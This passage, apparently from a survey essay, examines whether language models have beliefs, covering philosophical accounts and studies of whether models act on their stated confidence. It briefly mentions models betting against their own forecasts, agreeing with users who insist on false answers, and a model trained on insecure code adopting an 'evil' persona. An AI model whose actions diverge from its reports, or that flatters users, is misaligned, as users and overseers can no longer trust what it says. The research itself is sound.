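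When a photocopier copies a biography, the word "Shakespeare" on the new page still refers to the poet, because it traces back to an author who was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. New sentences can also derive their meaning from earlier text. For example, a program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with a random one from its files. The result might be "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, false and meaningful, though the program believes nothing. A language model might be a much more elaborate program of this kind.

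Invented names are harder to explain on the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", a pamphleteer who played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was later arrested and executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so GPT-4 can't have taken the reference from its training data.

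Defenders of the library view could argue that a person's intentions attach the name "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre, perhaps those of the user who wrote the prompt. But if a random program had produced the same prompt, the name would apparently still refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider readers a more promising candidate, but worry that a reader would understand the same words equally well if the wind had blown them into sand, where they would mean nothing. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 intended the name for Robespierre. This also predicts its answers to further questions, for example that Marion Starlight was born in Arras.

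A defender of the library view could also treat the name as shorthand for the description that follows it. GPT-4 could have learned every part of that description from texts about Robespierre, and the description alone would lead to Arras. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the example should raise the confidence of anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, though they don't claim it is a proof. Interpretationism is the view that a system has certain beliefs if attributing them to it, along with suitable desires, predicts its behaviour well enough.

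### Information cut off from inference

In 1978, the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that people's minds contain information they don't believe. An English speaker hears at once that "the dog bark" is wrong, so something in the speaker's brain must carry information about the rules of grammar. Suppose the speaker also believes that if English has a certain rule, Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar is mistaken. A speaker who believed that English had the rule would conclude that Chomsky was mistaken, but the brain state that carries the rule doesn't lead to that conclusion. It helps the speaker judge sentences and does almost nothing else, and the speaker can't report what it contains.

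A model's information about Canberra might be similarly isolated. The model might use it to complete sentences about capitals but not to plan a journey. Some facts that researchers have edited into models are isolated in this way and don't change the models' answers to related questions.

The usual reply is that isolation comes in degrees, and people's beliefs aren't perfectly connected either. A host can know that a guest is vegetarian and that a sauce contains anchovies, and serve the guest the sauce anyway. We would still say the host believed both things. Stich's argument therefore gives a test for each piece of stored content. It can't show that language models have no beliefs at all, because a model could pass the test for Canberra and fail it for some obscure date.

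### Does learning to predict text aim at truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant that models have internal states that represent the world, but ask whether any of these states are beliefs. Representing the world isn't enough, because imagining does that too. Beliefs, unlike imaginings, are supposed to be true. If I'm not the head chef of a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that I am, but believing it would be a defect, even if the belief made me more confident in the kitchen.

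A model trained only to predict text has a different standard to meet, which is accurate prediction. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text best, a state that belonged to that picture would be working correctly. True representations will often help with prediction, but on this argument none of them is a belief, because their truth is only a means of predicting text.

Hofweber and colleagues limit this conclusion to models that have had no further training. When people rank a chatbot's answers in later training, they can reward truthfulness. Truth may then become a standard for the model's internal states, making them beliefs.

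This reply may prove too much, because raters reward answers for being helpful, short or agreeable as well as for seeming true. If rewarding truth makes truth a standard for the model's states, rewarding agreeableness should make agreeableness a standard too, and a state that led the model to agree about Sydney would be working properly. It may also be a mistake to grant the original argument, since the same reasoning would apply to people. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and true beliefs presumably helped with both. If that doesn't stop people from having beliefs, it isn't clear why training for prediction should stop a model from having them.

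A cruder version of the argument is that models only predict the next token and therefore can't believe or reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. This argument leaves out the training that comes after next-token prediction, and the goal that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does.

### A model that can play anyone

The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no training as an assistant, continued a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. Anthropic points out that writing this requires the model to represent what both characters believe and want. The model can't share David's knowledge and Linda's ignorance at once, so it must be able to represent beliefs without holding them, as a novelist does.

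The helpful assistant in a chatbot may be just one of the characters a language model can play. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an early account of this kind, developed by Murray Shanahan and others, in which a model can play any of a vast range of characters. One could take this to mean that no individual is present, only a model that is nothing like a person and some short-lived roles. The assistant would then be saying "Canberra" because that answer fits its role. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, adds that telling a model to play a villain reverses its apparent beliefs and desires at once.

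*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) argues that role play normally requires somebody to play the role. An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round. If the comparison with acting is exact, the model should also have beliefs of its own, distinct from the character's. If it has none, "role play" doesn't describe what it is doing. Keeling and Street (2026) reject the view that the characters are only projections in the user's mind. Beckmann and Butlin report that researchers' thinking about personas has shifted. Developers now train models to settle by default into one assistant with a consistent character, so the assistant is less like a role that the model happens to be playing.

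The villain example is weaker than it looks, because a person who agrees to play a villain also starts talking differently at once. What stays the same would be more informative. Suppose the villain lies to everyone about Australia's capital but addresses a forged letter to the Australian parliament in Canberra. The villain and the assistant have different values but rely on the same stored fact.

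### Acting as if Canberra were the capital

Which of these replies works depends on what a belief is. Dispositionalism holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, as if it were true. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definitions of belief and desire. A person believes that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if P and their other beliefs were true. A person desires that P if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if their beliefs were true.

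These accounts define belief and desire partly in terms of each other, so no single action can settle what someone believes. If a document has to reach the Australian parliament and a model books a courier to Sydney, the model may believe that Sydney is the capital. But it may instead know that the capital is Canberra and want to please a user who said Sydney, or it may have nothing that amounts to a desire to deliver the document. An observer has to work out beliefs and desires together from many actions in different circumstances.

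Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the definitions to language agents, which are programs that give a language model a memory and a way of planning. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town built in 2023 around GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant has a file of sentences that record its background and what it has observed. The program picks out the important sentences and has the model write a plan for the day. One inhabitant, according to its file, wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. It met all the other inhabitants, invited them, asked which activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

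The sentences in the file stored information, as an atlas does, but they also guided what the inhabitant did. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a language agent has beliefs on any plausible version of dispositionalism based only on behaviour and thinking. The believer is the whole program, including its files and planning routine. The conclusion doesn't automatically apply to GPT-3.5 alone, which had no lasting memory or errands.

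Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that having a belief consists of having a certain pattern of behaviour, feeling and thought, much as being an extravert consists of having a pattern of behaviour and feeling. For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so if asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted at the sight of them and thinks a little less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend in a pair. On this view, the believer's brain or program matters only insofar as it supports the pattern.

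Because the pattern includes feelings and other conscious experiences, a system without consciousness could be at most an in-between case of belief. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time, so he proposes the term "belief*" for the pattern without its conscious part. A model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on it where relevant, such as when asked which lake lies in the capital. A model that answers correctly in a quiz but changes its answer whenever a user insists on Sydney would presumably be somewhere between having the belief* and lacking it.

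Schwitzgebel defends this account partly by asking why people care about beliefs. We want to know what a friend thinks of dungarees so that we can choose a present and guess how she will feel about it, and we seldom care how her brain is wired. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also give little weight to wiring, but they don't think belief requires conscious experience. They argue that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

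### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Interpretationism also looks at behaviour, but it emphasises how an interpreter could make sense of it. Daniel Dennett held that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what a speaker believes.

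Interpretationism would be far too permissive if any possible interpretation counted, since one could say that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground. Lederman and Mahowald explain that interpretationists can reject this interpretation because gravity explains the fall just as simply and better predicts what would happen in other circumstances. When a person buys coffee, the alternative to "she wants coffee and thinks they sell it here" is an account of her cells, which is far more complicated and predicts little more.

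As with the coffee drinker, a complete physical description of a language model is useless for everyday prediction. Nobody can work out from billions of weights how it will answer a question about Canberra. But there are also simpler rules for predicting its answers, such as that it agrees with whatever the user has just said, and attributing a belief has to predict better than these too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that highly capable models are coherent enough for belief attributions to predict their behavior well, while early ones were not.

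The standard objection to interpretationism is that a system may lack beliefs even if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored every possible short conversation. It would look up what the user had typed and print the matching reply. The machine might talk exactly as a person does, yet most people find it hard to credit it with beliefs. Millière and Buckner note that language models can't be literal versions of Block's machine, since they produce text that is nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. So the example may refute interpretationism without showing that language models have no beliefs.

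In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that the models people interact with have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that P if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists use this kind of test for belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is ever a belief.

He readily admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon complains that by this standard even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quasi-desired to know more about its users, although talking to a modern model seems different in kind. The notion leaves out whatever that difference is, but it still distinguishes the two systems. ELIZA's behaviour supports a couple of attributions, which stop fitting after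 a few exchanges, whereas a current model's behaviour supports thousands that still fit under questioning. Shevlin would describe such differences as matters of degree along several dimensions, so that a person, a model and a simpler machine could all have belief-like states to different extents.

### States that do the work of beliefs

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role of belief. According to a survey that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, it is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. Representationalists and interpretationists can agree about most cases and still require different evidence. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a user who mentions a personal detail that the model brings up later. An interpretationist might conclude from this alone that something formed a belief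 and used it. A representationalist would also look inside the model for a state that carried the detail from the user's mention to the model's later use of it.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take the two halves of the definition separately. For the first half, they collect five conditions from rival theories of what it takes for a state to represent something:

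1. It carries information about the world.
2. It helps cause the system's behaviour.
3. The system reasons with it in familiar ways.
4. Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
5. It arose through a process of selection.

Carrying information is a matter of probability. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if, given certain background conditions,

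P(p | state) = 1

Other accounts require only that the state make p more likely. Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is an example of how researchers check for this. Nobody had described the board to the model, but a probe (a small classifier that reads information from activations) identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

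Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five conditions, but their evidence comes from different representations. They illustrate information with Othello boards, and structure with colours and directions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general claim that models represent the world than for the claim that they have any particular representation, such as one of Canberra.

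Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate over the second half of the definition, which requires a belief to guide action. The requirement is needed because a novelist's picture of a character might meet the five conditions without being something the novelist believes. They ask whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive of goals, but the data as a whole inconclusive. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for deciding when an internal representation is enough like a belief.

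Some philosophers add that beliefs are subject to norms, which require them to fit together as well as to be true. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't is irrational because they break a norm that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. On this view, a model that contradicts itself could be either irrational or arational, so the contradiction alone doesn't show that it has no beliefs. An interpretationist has to count the same contradiction as some evidence against belief, because each one makes the model harder to predict as a rational agent.

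### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think that all this starts in the wrong place. They begin with what anybody can observe. Ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers it correctly. They then add a series of links between mental states:

- Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about it.
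- Anything that knows things believes them.
- Anything that answers questions performs actions.
- Anything that performs actions has intentions, and therefore goals.

Their conclusion, the "Whole Hog Thesis", is that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents that believe, want and plan.

Cappelen and Dever treat the answers as evidence of a mind, in the way that Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence that Jones is the murderer. They deny that their argument is a simple form of the view that behaving in the right way is all there is to having a mind. Someone can hold a knife and be innocent, but that possibility alone doesn't make Jones any less of a suspect. Similarly, they argue, imaginary machines like Block's show only that the evidence could mislead. On their view, a sceptic has to name a feature that such machines lack and people have, explain why it matters,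 and show that language models lack it too.

They also argue that strange mistakes show little about whether language models have minds, since children invent things, ignore questions and act on the advice of imaginary friends, and nobody doubts that children have minds. They also reject the view that Claude can answer a question about the capital of Spain without knowing the capital, because teachers set exams on the assumption that right answers indicate knowledge.

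But right answers are evidence of knowledge only to the extent that they would be unlikely without it. A teacher learns less about what pupils know from an open-book exam. Hofweber and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's knowing something from our coming to know it by using the model. People can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, although the snow does not know this. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a schoolchild, like a model, learned about Madrid from other people's sentences, which seems right. The exam therefore has to include questions whose answers are not in the book, and the altered stories about Sam's bag showed how much a model's score can change on such questions.

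Other philosophers reject even the opening observation that ChatGPT answers questions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If so, ChatGPT has never answered a question. Both sides agree that answering a question requires intentions. But Cappelen and Dever infer the intentions from the answers, so their argument won't persuade someone who starts by denying the intentions, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye do, and the reverse is also true.

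### Must a believer understand belief?

Davidson argued in papers from 1975 and 1982 that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. If he was right, a model that didn't understand how anyone could believe something false would have no beliefs of its own.

Davidson argued, roughly, that to have a belief, one must understand that one could be mistaken. This requires grasping the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be, which in turn requires the concept of belief. He gave surprise as an example. A man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. According to Davidson, he can be surprised only if he notices that what he believed was false, and noticing this involves a belief about a belief.

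Davidson also thought that the concept of belief comes only with language, through interpreting what other people say, which rules out animals. He discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. The dog could be described as thinking that the cat is in the oak, in the oldest tree in sight, or in the same tree as last time. Davidson saw no way to choose between such descriptions, and doubted that a creature has a particular belief if nothing settles which one it is. He accepted that talk of what dogs think is useful for explaining them but, unlike Dennett, didn't think that its usefulness made it true.

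Davidson's argument implies that animals and infants have no beliefs, which many philosophers regard as a reason to reject it. A baby who can't yet speak will look for a toy where she saw somebody hide it. Three-year-olds who fail Sally's test also know where the chocolate is, but they may have the concept of belief and fail for other reasons. That reply is harder to make about babies, because Davidson tied the concept of belief to language.

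The first step seems to be the weak one. A believer has to be able to make mistakes and correct them, but it doesn't follow that a believer must understand what a mistake is. A baby who finds the box empty can stop searching there and try the basket. She has replaced one view of the world with another, without needing to think of the earlier view as something she believed. Surprise may also require only a mismatch between what she expected and what she found.

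Language models meet Davidson's language requirement, which dogs fail, and they can write things like "I said Sydney earlier, but that was wrong." Whether that sentence expresses an understanding of error is as hard to establish as whether a correct answer about Sally expresses an understanding of her belief. If Davidson's argument did succeed, models' mixed results on false-belief stories would count against their having beliefs. Without his argument, those results are little evidence either way.

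### Which entity would have the beliefs?

If a language model's output expresses a belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it isn't obvious what holds that belief. The same weights serve millions of conversations, and the assistant may say "Canberra" in one and play a confused tourist who says "Sydney" in another.

Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates. The simplest is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. Chalmers rejects this because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. A particular piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single conversation may move from a computer in New York to others in Texas and then California, and a single chip may process many conversations at once.

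The remaining candidates for the user's conversation partner are tied to a conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. But some services switch models mid-conversation, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. Chalmers therefore prefers a "thread", a series of instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. On this view, the user is still talking to the same partner after the model changes.

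Congdon raises an extreme case as a problem for threads. Engineers could in principle alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and he expects the reply would still be coherent, though he had not tried it. If coherence is all that holds a thread together, even two different models alternating in this way could produce a single thread.

Jonathan Birch thinks that no lasting believer is present at all. In his view, successive steps of a conversation share only the transcript and the same or similar weights, which is too little to make them stages of one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores vectors (lists of numbers) that later tokens draw on through attention. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on

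8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000

separate streams, each of which carries a signal of 128 numbers. A new model that took over the conversation couldn't use these vectors and would have to process the transcript again from the beginning. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread, and accept that a conversation with two models may involve two minds.

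Birch could answer that the large number of streams adds nothing to what he already counted. The same weights applied to the same transcript produce the same vectors, apart from rounding. If a server deleted the vectors and recomputed them, the conversation would continue as before. People who lost their memories, by contrast, would not get them back by reading a transcript of their lives. So it is unclear whether the streams connect the steps in a way that matters or are just an efficient way of rereading the transcript.

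Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, one confined to a single conversation and one that can recur across conversations. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code also took on an "evil" character on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have found directions in models' activations that correspond to character traits. These results suggest that a persona has some basis inside the model and is not just a user's impression.

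The answer may depend on which belief we ask about. A model can use the stored link between Australia and its capital, Canberra, in nearly every conversation and persona, but "This user thinks the capital is Sydney" exists in only one conversation. A belief that one should never deceive users might belong to the assistant persona and disappear when the model plays a villain.

The choice of entity affects interpretationists most. Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for entities whose behaviour a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires can predict, without dividing the system into too many entities. This last condition is essential because a researcher who could explain every contradiction by positing another believer would find coherence whatever the model did. The researcher therefore has to specify the entity before examining its behaviour.

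### What would count as evidence

In the example of the errand to the Australian parliament, philosophical accounts of belief differ on what would count as a sign that the model believes Canberra is the capital.

| Account | Evidence for the belief | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism, behaviour only | It relies on Canberra in answers, bookings and inferences, however users phrase the task | It says "Canberra" but plans as if the capital were Sydney |
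| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | The same, with signs of conscious experience | It has no conscious experience, so it is at most an in-between case |
| Interpretationism | Attributing the belief predicts new behaviour better than simpler rules do | Every new context needs another exception |
| Representationalism | One internal state carries the fact and guides both answers and actions | The state affects quiz answers and nothing else |
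| Belief as answerable to truth | Training selected the state for making answers true | Training rewarded only prediction or agreement |
| Davidson's view | It understands that it could be wrong about the capital | It handles "believe" and "wrong" only as familiar phrases |

On any of these accounts, asking the model whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia would do little to show whether it does. Its training data includes many sentences in which people say what they believe, and its developers may have trained it to claim or deny having beliefs.

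Different accounts of belief can support different verdicts on the same results. If the model sent every document to Canberra, but one internal state produced its quiz answers and an unrelated one produced its bookings, an interpretationist could credit it with a single firm belief. A representationalist would see two states, and might doubt that either was connected widely enough to be a belief. If the model instead stored the fact in one well-connected state but agreed with every user who said the capital was Sydney, the representationalist could say that it believed the capital was Canberra and concealed this, while a dispositionalist might call it an in-between case.

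Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't settle such cases by looking inside models alone, because methods that match internal states to beliefs are too fragile. An experiment could combine internal and behavioural evidence by altering the state that seems to carry the fact and then observing where the courier goes. If the model's answers, bookings and inferences all changed from Canberra to Sydney, representationalists would have found a state that functions in many ways like a belief, and dispositionalists and interpretationists would have seen the change in behaviour they require. The experiment would not answer Schwitzgebel's question of whether the model was conscious, or Davidson's question of whether it understood that it could be wrong.

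## Whether models act on the beliefs they report

On most accounts of belief, a believer tends to act on what it believes. Researchers can test this most precisely when a model reports its belief as a probability. If it reports a 60% chance of rain, for example, they can work out which bets on rain it should accept.

The 60% is an elicited belief, an answer a model gives when asked what it thinks is true. It may differ from the model's degree of belief, which is how likely the model actually takes rain to be, if it has any such belief. The model could have learned from its training text that careful forecasters tend to write "about 60%" after a question about the weather, much as it learned that letters end with "Yours sincerely". The figure might be accurate, because careful forecasters often are, and still be unrelated to anything else the model does.

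### Three ways to get a number

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who say a model is 75% confident usually mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, though the evidence doesn't settle it. They also argue that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual ways of measuring them could be unreliable.

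One way to measure a model's confidence in a claim is to ask. A model asked how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* might answer "75%". But it picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it might say "90%" the next time. A researcher can ask a hundred times and see where the answers cluster, and people's reports vary too. A more serious problem is that the model may be imitating the way people talk about their confidence, which is harder to rule out.

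Another way is to ask the plain question repeatedly and count. If the model names Fincher 95 times in 100, the researcher infers a confidence of about 95%. The count depends on a setting called temperature, which the user chooses. The model gives each possible next token a raw score *x*, and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

p(k) = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 75% and "No" 25% when *T* is 1. Setting *T* to 0.5 raises "Yes" to 90%, and setting it to 2 lowers "Yes" to 63%, though nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and drawing from all the tokens and not just the likeliest ones. That removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. In people it often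 doesn't. Someone who is 60% sure that Fincher directed the film, and has no better candidate, will say "Fincher" every time.

The last way is to read the probability of "Yes" directly from the model's output. But this is the probability of a token, not of the proposition that a belief is about. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so perhaps the researcher should add up their probabilities. "Probably" is neither a yes nor a no, though, and nobody knows how to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

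These doubts are all about whether the number measures anything. A researcher can answer some of them by taking the easiest number to get and checking whether the model behaves accordingly.

### Odds of two to one

Suppose a bet wins *r* points if it rains and loses 1 point if it doesn't. For someone who thinks the chance of rain is *p*, the average gain is

p × r − (1 − p)

This is above zero when

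p > 1 / (r + 1)

At odds of 2 to 1, *r* is 2 and the threshold is one third. A model that reports a 60% chance of rain should accept, since its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. At 19 to 1, it should accept at any reported chance above 5%.

A model that gives a claim a 60% probability but refuses a favourable bet on it has not necessarily contradicted itself. The rule that one should accept any bet with a positive average gain holds for someone who cares only about that average, but a cautious person may turn down a good bet for fear of losing. It is also unclear what value points have for a language model, or whether a researcher could give them any. Researchers have dealt with these problems either by telling the model what to maximise or by designing tests that work regardless of its preferences.

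### Betting against their own forecasts

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, told seven models what to maximise. They began with a fair coin and a market that put the chance of heads at 25%. A market price works as a threshold: at 25%, a bet on heads pays 3 to 1, which is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance is higher. Six of the seven models always bet on the better side. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini 2.5 also staked exactly the right amount, which was all of their $100 if they were maximising average winnings. If they were maximising the logarithm of their wealth, which rewards caution, it was

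stake = (p − price) / (1 − price)

or a third of the money in this case.

The test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. One was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic will have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The researchers asked each model how likely the event was. Separately, they showed it the market's probability, 45.4% in this example, and asked it to bet in line with its own estimate.

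No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its own confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. Pal and colleagues report that models often bet against their own confidence even when they had said it was high.

Caution can't explain these results, because a cautious bettor stakes less but has no reason to back the worse side. Learning from the market can't easily explain them either. A model that had said 30% might sensibly raise its estimate on seeing the market's 45.4%, but it should still bet against the event unless its new estimate exceeded the market's. The prompt is a more likely explanation. The coin prompt contained a worked example of a bet on each side, but the printed prompt for the Metaculus questions has only one example, which ends in a bet on "Yes". Models that copied it would make bets that agreed with one another but not with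 their forecasts. This also fits the finding that each model mostly chose the same side whether it was maximising its winnings or their logarithm. The study did not test a prompt with the example reversed, so how much the example mattered is unknown.

The researchers also gave the models trivia questions and a search tool, and told them to search only if they were unsure. They did not say how unsure a model had to be, so to be consistent, a model only had to search less often as its confidence rose. That pattern would score +1, and the reverse would score −1. Most scores were positive but well below 1. For Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small, one of the two measures of confidence had almost no relation to searching.

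In a third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers checked whether it abandoned answers more readily when it was less sure of them. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. The two GPT models had mostly bet against their forecasts, but they were the best at standing by their confident answers. It seems that a model can act in line with its confidence in one kind of task but not in another.

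Acting consistently with reported beliefs is also different from having accurate ones. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In Pal and colleagues' tests, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, though this is a rough figure because they tested only seven models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, but a model that takes on a task because it wrongly expects to succeed is still acting on its belief.

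*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) measured calibration and consistency separately in a chess variant with hidden information, where a model listed candidate squares along with its moves. In 91 captures for which it had listed at least two squares, the model captured on a listed square 26% of the time, no better than chance. The lists were short, so the model may have considered squares it didn't name.

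Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap they found. The methods of asking may miss the confidence the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to find. They think both probably contribute. Newer models have since replaced all seven that they tested.

### When a wrong answer costs a hundred points

The same arithmetic applies when a model has to decide whether to answer a question at all. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, took away λ points for a wrong one, and gave nothing for declining. A model with confidence *c* should answer only if

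c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 points, a model needs to be 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, 99% sure. The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, partly on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields.

The models answered nearly every question, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence on the exam averaged 51%, far below the level needed to justify answering under the larger penalties. With penalties of 10 or more, its choice of whether to answer was consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. If a simple program had made that choice by applying the formula to the model's stated confidence, the average result would have improved from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale where a wrong answer loses about 1 point. The stated confidence was therefore useful for deciding when to answer,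 but the model didn't use it that way. Instructing the model to do so changed almost nothing.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's confidence. Then they asked the same questions with the added option of not answering. The less confident a model had been the first time, the more likely it was to decline. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the other factors they tested, such as the topic of the question. A model's stated confidence also helped to predict its behavior even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities in its output, so it did not merely repeat those probabilities.

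The researchers then adjusted Gemma's activations to change its confidence. Gemma declined less often when they adjusted them to raise confidence and more often when they adjusted them to lower it. This is some evidence that confidence causes the decision. But they found the adjustment by comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to declining with questions on which the preference was slight, so it may have directly changed Gemma's inclination to decline as well as its confidence.

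The instructions could account for much of the disagreement between the two studies. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no right answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In another test, they told models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, and the models' behaviour followed it. Wang and colleagues stated only a penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. Evidently, a model's confidence can affect whether it answers even if the model doesn't turn a penalty into a threshold. Developers also train chatbots to answer questions, and this habit may be strong enough to hide any effect of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had to leave out Llama 3.1 70B because it declined only 4% of the time.

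### Testing without knowing what the model wants

Testing a model's belief with a bet or a penalty assumes that the model is trying to earn points. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, February 2026) presents two tests that don't need this assumption. The researchers ask a model how likely it is that a patient has a disease, and in a separate conversation ask it to diagnose the same patient. They know which patients actually had the disease.

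If the report contains everything the model knows about the patient's chances, then once somebody has seen the report, the diagnosis should reveal nothing more about the truth:

P(ill | report, action) = P(ill | report)

A model might report a 20% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnose 30 as ill and 70 as healthy. If 6 of the 30 and 14 of the 70 have the disease, the rate is 20% in both groups and the model passes the test. If 12 of the 30 and 8 of the 70 have it, the model was using information that its report left out to pick out patients more likely to have the disease. The report doesn't have to be accurate, since a model would also pass if the true rate were 35% in both groups.

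Reports and diagnoses made at random would pass as well, because neither would say anything about the patients. The other test therefore checks that choices shift steadily as the report shifts. With two options this is simple: the higher the reported chance of disease, the more often the model should diagnose it. But the models could also defer, which meant making no diagnosis, and a sensible doctor might defer most often in the middle of the range. The general condition is that for any two reports *p* < *p′*,

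Σ q_a(p) × d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) × d_a

Here *q_a*(*p*) is how often the model takes action *a* when it reports probability *p* that the patient is ill, and *d_a* is how much more the action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Suppose *d* is 0 for declaring the patient healthy, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing the disease. If the model reports 10%, and it declares 90% of such patients healthy and defers on the rest, multiplying each action's frequency by its *d* and adding the results gives a total of 0.05. If at 50% it defers on 60% of patients and splits the others evenly between the other two actions, the total is 0.5. If at 90% it diagnoses 90% of patients and defers on the rest, the total is 0.95. The totals rise steadily, even though deferring becomes more common and then less common. Nobody knows the model's real values of *d*, so the researchers search for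 any values that would make the totals rise, and the model fails the test only if none exist.

The researchers applied both tests to GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of whether the report is complete. The table shows the size of the failures as the percentage drop in error when the researchers predicted the patient's true condition from the model's action and report together instead of from the report alone.

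| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
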